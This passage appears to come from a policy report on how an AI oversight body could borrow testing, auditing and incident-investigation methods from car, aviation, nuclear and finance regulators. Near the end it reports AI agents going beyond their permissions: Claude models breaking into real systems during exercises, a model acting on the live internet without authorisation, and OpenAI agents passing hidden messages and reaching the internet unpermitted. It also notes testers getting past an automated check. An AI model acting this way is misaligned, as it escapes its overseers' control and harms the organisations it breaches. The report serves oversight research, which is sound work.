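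Tesla updated most of the cars quickly, reaching about 90% by the first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But those figures count installations and don't measure how drivers behaved afterwards.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another into the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The agency had found 20 crashes in updated cars. When its engineers covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update, they found no difference in when driver warnings began.

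Twenty crashes in a little over four months is fewer than five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in the roughly 13 months from August 2022 to the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month. The apparently large improvement is uncertain because the 20 were a preliminary count, crash reports can arrive late, and nobody published the miles driven on Autopilot in each period. The laboratory test is probably better evidence, though it covered only one part of the remedy.

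The public has learned little since. Tesla asked for its entire first reply to be kept confidential, so no public version exists (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024)). Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline gives the inquiry's opening date but no result. Waymo's software fix has also come under suspicion. CBT News reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a similar inquiry into 2,895 driverless Waymo cars over violations involving school buses, most of which happened after Waymo had finished updating the software. An AI regulator that orders a change to the way people supervise an agent should expect similar doubts about whether the change worked. Before accepting the change, it should set a date for repeating the original test.

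### Warnings that come too late

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD, a separate product from Autopilot, examines whether the system can detect when it needs help. FSD relies solely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can obscure. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system warned of poor visibility only immediately before impact or not at all, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla began work on an improvement the day after it reported the fatal crash, and concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

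NHTSA's follow-up letter in July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a good model for questioning an AI developer. It asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise that something is blocking its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The same questions would suit an AI agent that has met a task beyond its ability, because a supervisor who relies on the agent to raise the alarm can't respond until it does. Electrek (2026) highlighted another request, which asks why Tesla changed the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

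Better driver monitoring also has limits. Tesla now mainly uses a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes, but according to Tesla's manual it does not work if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Owners have reportedly fooled it with dolls' heads. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was in use. Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away". If she is right, no sensor can establish that someone is attentive, so the regulator has to look at what people do when something goes wrong.

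### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had no drivers in its taxis who could be blamed for a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

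The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. They played a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but that a bad internet connection had interfered in several meetings. More than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October.

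On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service because it judged the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

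Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise was the law firm's client, so the firm may have been lenient. But if the finding is correct, the case is more worrying for a regulator, because officials were misled for ten days without anyone planning it. They had depended on the company to volunteer the worst fact about its own product. A regulator is safer if it automatically receives the original recordings and logs and has a second source to compare them with, which the DMV had by luck.

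Even a company that wants to be open about its crashes may not be able to identify them all. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in how it stored and labelled data had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025 NHTSA also began auditing Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months late or more, although they were generally due within one to five days (Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026)).

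### California's ladder of permits

California could suspend Cruise at once because the company needed the state's permission to operate. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver on board, then tests without one, and finally applies to deploy its cars to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since driverless permits began in 2018.

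California now requires companies to reach set mileages as they move up from stage to stage, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. The DMV's 2025 draft set 50,000 miles per stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash is good evidence only that the true rate is below one crash in about 17,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so showing with the same confidence that a system matches them would take 1.5 million crash-free miles. For deaths, which occur at a little over one per 100 million miles, it would take about 250 million miles without one. Test mileage can reveal a bad system early but can't prove that a good one is safe, which is presumably why the new rules also require a safety case (Covington (2026)).

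The rules also cover people who help driverless cars remotely. A remote driver steers the car over a live link, while a remote assistant gives guidance, such as confirming that the car may go round a parked lorry, and leaves the driving to the car. Driverless services can use a lot of this help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists qualifications, training and permitting requirements for both jobs. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reported that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that police can cite them for moving violations. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to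 Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Manufacturers must now report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as collisions and miles driven. Failures, hard braking and stuck cars are much more common than crashes, so trends in them appear sooner. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or operation in bad weather without suspending it. In August 2023, two months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV had relied on a request to get the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

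The ladder of permits has a large loophole because it applies only from Level 3 upwards. A company that keeps a person in the driving seat and calls the system Level 2 needs no such permit, however rarely that person does anything. A law that exempts any AI agent with a human supervisor could easily create the same loophole, because developers will name a supervisor just to qualify. The exemption should therefore depend on evidence that the supervisor catches mistakes.

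### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a driver either fully responsible for the driving or not responsible at all. A government minister may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance to consumers in a way likely to make them think it is self-driving.

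Every authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. That person is still responsible for matters such as insurance and has to stay fit to drive. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

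If the car needs the user-in-charge to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. Once that time runs out, the user loses immunity, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who has not responded. Autopilot's drivers, by contrast, were responsible throughout, including in the last second, after the system had disengaged.

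The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Ministers must monitor how these cars perform in general, assess this against published safety principles, and report every year. No country has given an AI body an equivalent duty, and this duty would be the simplest part of the Act to copy. The Act creates statutory inspectors, who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. It also covers the kind of conduct at issue in the Cruise case by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

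Most of this has not yet been put into practice. In June 2025 the government set a target of implementing the full Act in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward to spring 2026 its pilots of driverless taxi and bus services, which fall under a separate permit scheme. The standard is also vague. Careful and competent drivers differ, and the safety principles will have to specify how much better than these drivers a car should be, and on which roads.

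American companies, by contrast, can still start service after certifying their vehicles themselves. On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, after certifying that the cars met federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### What carries over to AI agents

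The British rule on responsibility would suit AI agents well. At present, the research head whose agent answers her letters is like a driver on Autopilot, responsible for three hundred messages that she doesn't have time to read. Under a rule like Britain's, the provider would be responsible for routine replies that it had declared the agent fit to send on its own. She would become responsible when the agent passed her a case, provided that she had time to deal with it and the agent did nothing irreversible while it waited. Providers would then have a reason to be realistic about what their agents can do unsupervised.

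Permissions could also rise in stages. The agent might first draft letters for approval, then send them to colleagues, and only later write to journalists. A major new model should return to an earlier stage, because experience with the old one may not apply. After an incident, investigators could ask, as NHTSA has, how long the warning was visible to the supervisor and how the supervisor responded. This needs only good logs, and it would complement the planted faults and drills that test supervisors beforehand.

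Other parts of the car regulators' approach depend on features that AI agents lack. A car has one task, on roads whose rules everyone knows, and its failures usually leave a wreck and a police report. Regulators can compare it with human drivers by the mile. An agent may both book flights and edit databases, and a regulator can learn little about the risk of one kind of action from a million of another. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as a leaked file or a subtle error in code, may go unnoticed for months. The body could require a separate record for each type of task, but it would have far less data on each, and none on the rarest and worst outcomes.

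Cars also have a fairly safe fallback, which is to stop. Even that went wrong at Cruise, where a manoeuvre designed to make the scene safer caused harm. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so each kind of work needs its own definition of a safe stop.

Even with all these advantages, NHTSA took 28 months to go from opening its investigation to a recall. At the latest estimated rate, the length of task that AI can finish would double almost eight times in that period. The product NHTSA was studying also kept the same basic job throughout. An AI body that waited for a comparable number of incidents would probably be judging a system no longer in use.

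## Who should carry out the tests: officials, companies or paid auditors?

Whoever runs the drills and plants the faults can make a bad result look better. A national body could leave the work to developers' own staff, send its own officials, or rely on private auditors. Regulators in other fields have tried all three, and each has failed badly at least once. The failures had more to do with who chose the examiner, who paid, and what the examiner could see than with whether the examiner was a public official.

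### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate the checking of aircraft to qualified private people. At Boeing, these people work in a special unit and are paid by the company, but they act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets its rules. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Under this system, no passenger on a major US airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018.

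The 737 MAX's engines are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

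Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, but it had evidence against this claim about human control. According to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's later simulator tests were also too easy, because test pilots dealt only with the movement of the tail, while the crews of the two flights that crashed also faced several other alerts at once.

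The FAA did not fully understand how powerful the software had become either. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the version of MCAS in service could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, while the safety analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what airlines had to teach pilots about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. US airlines' pilot manuals did not explain the system. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking, published by the House committee, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

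Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of a manufacturer's unit and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The provision most relevant to AI bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the FAA has itself validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

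The reform seems to have partly worked. An expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against unit members, though managers could still affect their pay.

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. OpenAI approves its own safety cases, and these can rest on estimates like the 30 minutes it allows staff to rule out a false alarm. A developer may reasonably run its own weekly drills, since it can do so cheaply. But the body should never accept a developer's estimate of how fast its staff will react without testing some of those staff itself.

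### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, usually at least two per site. It began the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

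Inspectors who spend years at the same site may come to see things the company's way. The NRC has long limited its inspectors to seven years at one plant, and it restricts their ownership of shares in the industry. It also publishes a colour rating for each inspection finding and performance measure, from green through white and yellow to red. Worse colours bring more inspections, so a company knows in advance what a bad result will lead to.

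The arrangement failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years with inspectors on site, and the NRC had rated the plant a good performer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the inspections and the ratings had given the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information. The plant's owner later agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its staff had misled the NRC.

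Inspectors with an office at the plant still relied on what the owner told them, but they had access that a yearly visitor would lack and could turn up unannounced, as a stop drill on a night shift requires. An AI body could also copy the colour ratings, with a separate colour for each of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting in time. A developer with a fast stop button but exhausted reviewers would then get a green and a red, and could not hide the red in an average.

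### Auditors whom the client pays

Private auditors can bring in specialists whom a government can't hire, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security paid an agency to judge how safe the security was. If one agency seemed likely to be strict, the bank could take its business to another.

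The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. Rating agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the way they were paid was not the only cause of the poor ratings.

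Older evidence better isolates the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

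In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities, so that banks could no longer choose them. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and the financial regulator never set up such a system.

### The Gujarat trial

Economists have tested that kind of reform on pollution auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they made four changes:

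1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had invented them. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors.

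The factories' average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely their emissions vary), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This reduction matters more than the honest reports, because accurate audits do little for the people breathing the smoke unless they lead to change.

The trial can't establish how much each of the four changes contributed, because the same factories received all of them. But a simple calculation shows why they belong together. Suppose an honest bad report carries a chance *q* of losing a client worth *V* to the auditor, and a false pass carries a chance *b* of exposure, which would cost the auditor *F*. Honesty pays when

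*b* × *F* > *q* × *V*

Random assignment and central payment bring *q* close to zero, because the client no longer decides who gets the work. Repeat measurements raise *b*, and the accuracy bonus raises *F*.

In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists more than doubled the rate of official inspections at some Gujarati factories, but pollution hardly fell. Inspectors who chose their own targets had already been visiting the worst factories, so the extra visits mostly went to factories where there was less to find. An AI body should probably let its officials decide where to inspect, instead of giving them a quota of visits.

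### Licensed auditors for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

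Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so the audits available today can't fully protect against companies misleading regulators, as happened at Boeing, Davis-Besse and Cruise. Brundage and colleagues want research and early trials to change this. They also want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, and a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market the proposals are meant to build. But Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

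A similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create federally licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and it has not become law. A developer would need to retain an IVO if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller developers, down to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

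An IVO would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to disclose any important limit on that access. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not get the findings softened before the government saw them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

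The government could revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults. Oddly, though, IVOs would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is partly a political question. An engineer can measure how long a stop takes, but has no special authority to decide how many jobs or cures would justify a slow stop.

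The larger weakness is that each developer would choose its own IVO. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly GAO report on the IVOs' independence, but it does not require IVOs to be assigned at random or paid centrally. The scheme therefore looks more like the market for credit ratings than the reformed system in Gujarat, although the licence is a stronger safeguard than rating agencies had.

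The small number of developers makes this worse. If an auditor has five clients of equal size, and an unfavourable report carries a 50% chance of losing one for a year, the expected loss is 10% of the auditor's yearly income. If a false pass has a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed two years' income to outweigh that loss. If officials repeat enough of the tests to raise the chance to 20%, half a year's income is enough. Losing a licence could easily cost the auditor more than either figure, but that threat won't deter much if a false pass comes to light only after a disaster.

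In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will demand the least. It suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly where the stakes are high, and that an industry fund could pay them. These measures are close to the Gujarat reforms, but Anthropic lists them only as options and currently chooses its own evaluators.

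California has moved furthest towards a licensed profession of AI auditors. One law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In November, the governor's advisers recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. That recommendation is not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

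Random assignment would be harder with AI than with factories. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while AI has around five frontier developers and very few qualified evaluators. An evaluator who moves between rivals also knows the secrets of each. The body could assign evaluators for fixed terms of two or three years, so that they learn how a company works without coming to depend on its goodwill. It could also require a break before they move to a competitor.

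The Gujarat trial also relied on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney. Officials can repeat a stop drill or a test with planted faults in much the same way, but they can't check an overall judgement that a model is unlikely to escape control this way, because nobody has a true value to compare it with. For such judgements, the body could appoint two evaluators who work separately and publish their disagreements.

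### Evaluators inside the companies

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. He wants every frontier company to host outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, and compares this to bank supervision. He would accept either government staff or private organisations licensed by the government, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a planned bill in Congress, also want outsiders to check developers' work, but they have published only an outline so far. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

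Anthropic has already given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

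Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is on that tier. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi concludes that developers are doing something useful but have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

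Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team that size will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Bank supervision supports his view, since in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Teams of that size at five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, which is a lot to recruit but fewer than already work at the EU's AI Office.

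Banking also shows that access and staff are not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they identified. METR is in a weaker position than those supervisors because it can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and it has access at Anthropic's invitation.

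### Whether outsiders know enough

A hostile opinion column in Hot Air argues that nobody outside a frontier company has the expertise to audit one, and that the existing evaluators are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Auditors with both expertise and independence are hard to find, because most people who have built frontier models have worked for the companies they would be judging.

Much of the testing doesn't require a developer's expertise. To time a stop drill at three in the morning, an examiner needs a clock, access to the logs and the authority to choose the hour. Planting realistic faults takes more skill, but Apollo Research found ways past Anthropic's automated check without having built the model behind it. Nuclear inspectors, similarly, don't design reactors. Company experts may also withhold what they know. Some of Boeing's most expert staff knew about the test pilot's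 ten-second reaction and did not tell the FAA.

The objection is stronger when the task is to judge the model itself. Someone who has never trained a frontier model may not recognise a suspicious choice in its training, or know which records to ask for. But developers have no reliable way to judge a model either. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, in an essay covered by Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that approving models one by one would let companies carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval".

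If they are right, better auditors would not solve the problem, and an auditor's report should never serve as a general certificate of safety. It should list what the auditor tested, what happened and what the auditor could not test. The body could hire some former developers for the questions that need them, with a waiting period before they join and another before they return to industry, and leave the drills to people who have never worked in the industry.

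### Models that are still inside the company

A tester who sees a model only just before release misses the period when the developer's own agents were already using it. The incidents at OpenAI in July and September 2026 both happened during that period, one in a test environment and the other during training. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Staff may also give it more powerful access than any customer would, including to the code that trains its successor.

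The legislative proposals differ in how far they cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act would apply all of an IVO's duties to internal use. Anthropic's June framework would have developers' risk reports cover an internal model only if it is substantially riskier than those already on sale. The company would decide what counts as substantial before any outsider has seen the model. In November, Amodei went further and called for a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally.

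The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum of one report every six months. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling at the newest estimated rate, it would roughly triple between reports. An on-site evaluator can ask for a drill on the day a stronger model enters internal use, without waiting for the next report.

To test human control, evaluators would need access to the model, including versions without its usual safeguards, along with logs of what agents did, a list of the systems each agent can change, and a record of every alert and when someone opened it. They would also need to interview staff without a manager in the room, which METR has asked all developers to allow. Without the logs and alerts, nobody outside the company could check what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch.

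Anthropic does not share customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture with METR. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but withholding the architecture could become a problem. If a new architecture did more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in written text, supervisors would find it harder to follow, and an evaluator who could not see the design might not learn why. The body could let one or two cleared officials inspect the architecture on the company's premises and report only their conclusion.

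Giving more people access to a valuable model also raises the risk that someone will leak or steal it. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of what they can see. METR reduces the risk by working on Anthropic's own computers, so its evaluators don't have to take files away. Officials should accept such rules because they have to protect the public from a stolen model, but the company should not be able to use the rules to delay an urgent inspection.

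### Dividing the work

How quickly testing should move from government to private auditors could depend on the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that government should do the checking first, because no independent private market exists yet, and hand work to approved private auditors as that market develops. Brundage and colleagues would build up the private market faster, because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise or agility.

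| Work | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly drills and planted faults | Developer's staff, who send every raw result to the body | Cheap enough to do often |
| Surprise drills, secret faults and repeats of others' tests | Officials on site | They have no client to lose |
| Checking assumptions about how fast people react | Officials only | Boeing's delegated staff did not report contrary evidence |
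| Specialist tests and yearly review of safety cases | Licensed auditors, whom the body assigns and pays from a pool | Scarce expertise, without dependence on the client |

Officials would have to repeat enough tests to deter cheating, and a shortage of staff would do the most damage here. OpenAI's June proposal includes a deadline after which a developer may release its model even if CAISI has not finished evaluating it. A deadline protects companies from slow officials, but it also means an overworked agency would let models through untested. If the body falls behind, it should at least have to publish which tests it skipped.

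## How should the body learn from incidents and near misses?

Tests find only the failures that someone thought to test for. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of it. Anthropic explained in September that it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A national body will learn a good deal about human control from things that have already gone wrong, so it needs to hear about them, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

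### Why aviation keeps its investigator apart from its regulator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to change the rules. Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in a 1974 law, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. If the FAA investigated crashes itself, it would often be examining its own decisions.

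In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB partly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, a conclusion the FAA would have found hard to write about itself.

The NTSB has five board members and about 400 staff. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage and recordings, and subpoena records and witnesses. They bring in the manufacturer, the airline and the unions for their technical knowledge but keep out lawyers and insurers. The board alone decides the cause, and it can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a rule. US law also bars claimants from using the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping.

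The board's main tool is the published recommendation. The transportation secretary must answer any addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing one. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its roughly 15,000 recommendations. That is impressive for an agency that can't compel anyone, but a small change to a manual counts as much as an expensive redesign. Around 1970, the board began asking for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. The railways finished installing them in 2020, after Congress had made them compulsory. In 2017, the board asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using driver assistance in conditions it wasn't designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still hadn't by early 2020.

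An AI body that tests models, sets standards and licenses auditors would have the FAA's conflict of interest. On 4 August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The model had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute was right to report the incident, but a body should not be the only investigator of its own tests.

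### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

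Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA, whose analysts read each one, sometimes phone the sender, and then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if their record has been clean for the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

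NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. The reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because people choose what to report, and the promise of leniency makes them more likely to report events for which they fear punishment. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and once it has removed the names, it can't ask the people who filed them further questions.

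Records of near misses are also useful only if someone acts on them. After the Washington collision, the NTSB examined existing records for the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

### The incidents of 2026

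The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also followed a series of warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service on 12 May, without permission. In late May an internal team noticed this and also saw agents reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know about the message board or grasp what the messages meant.

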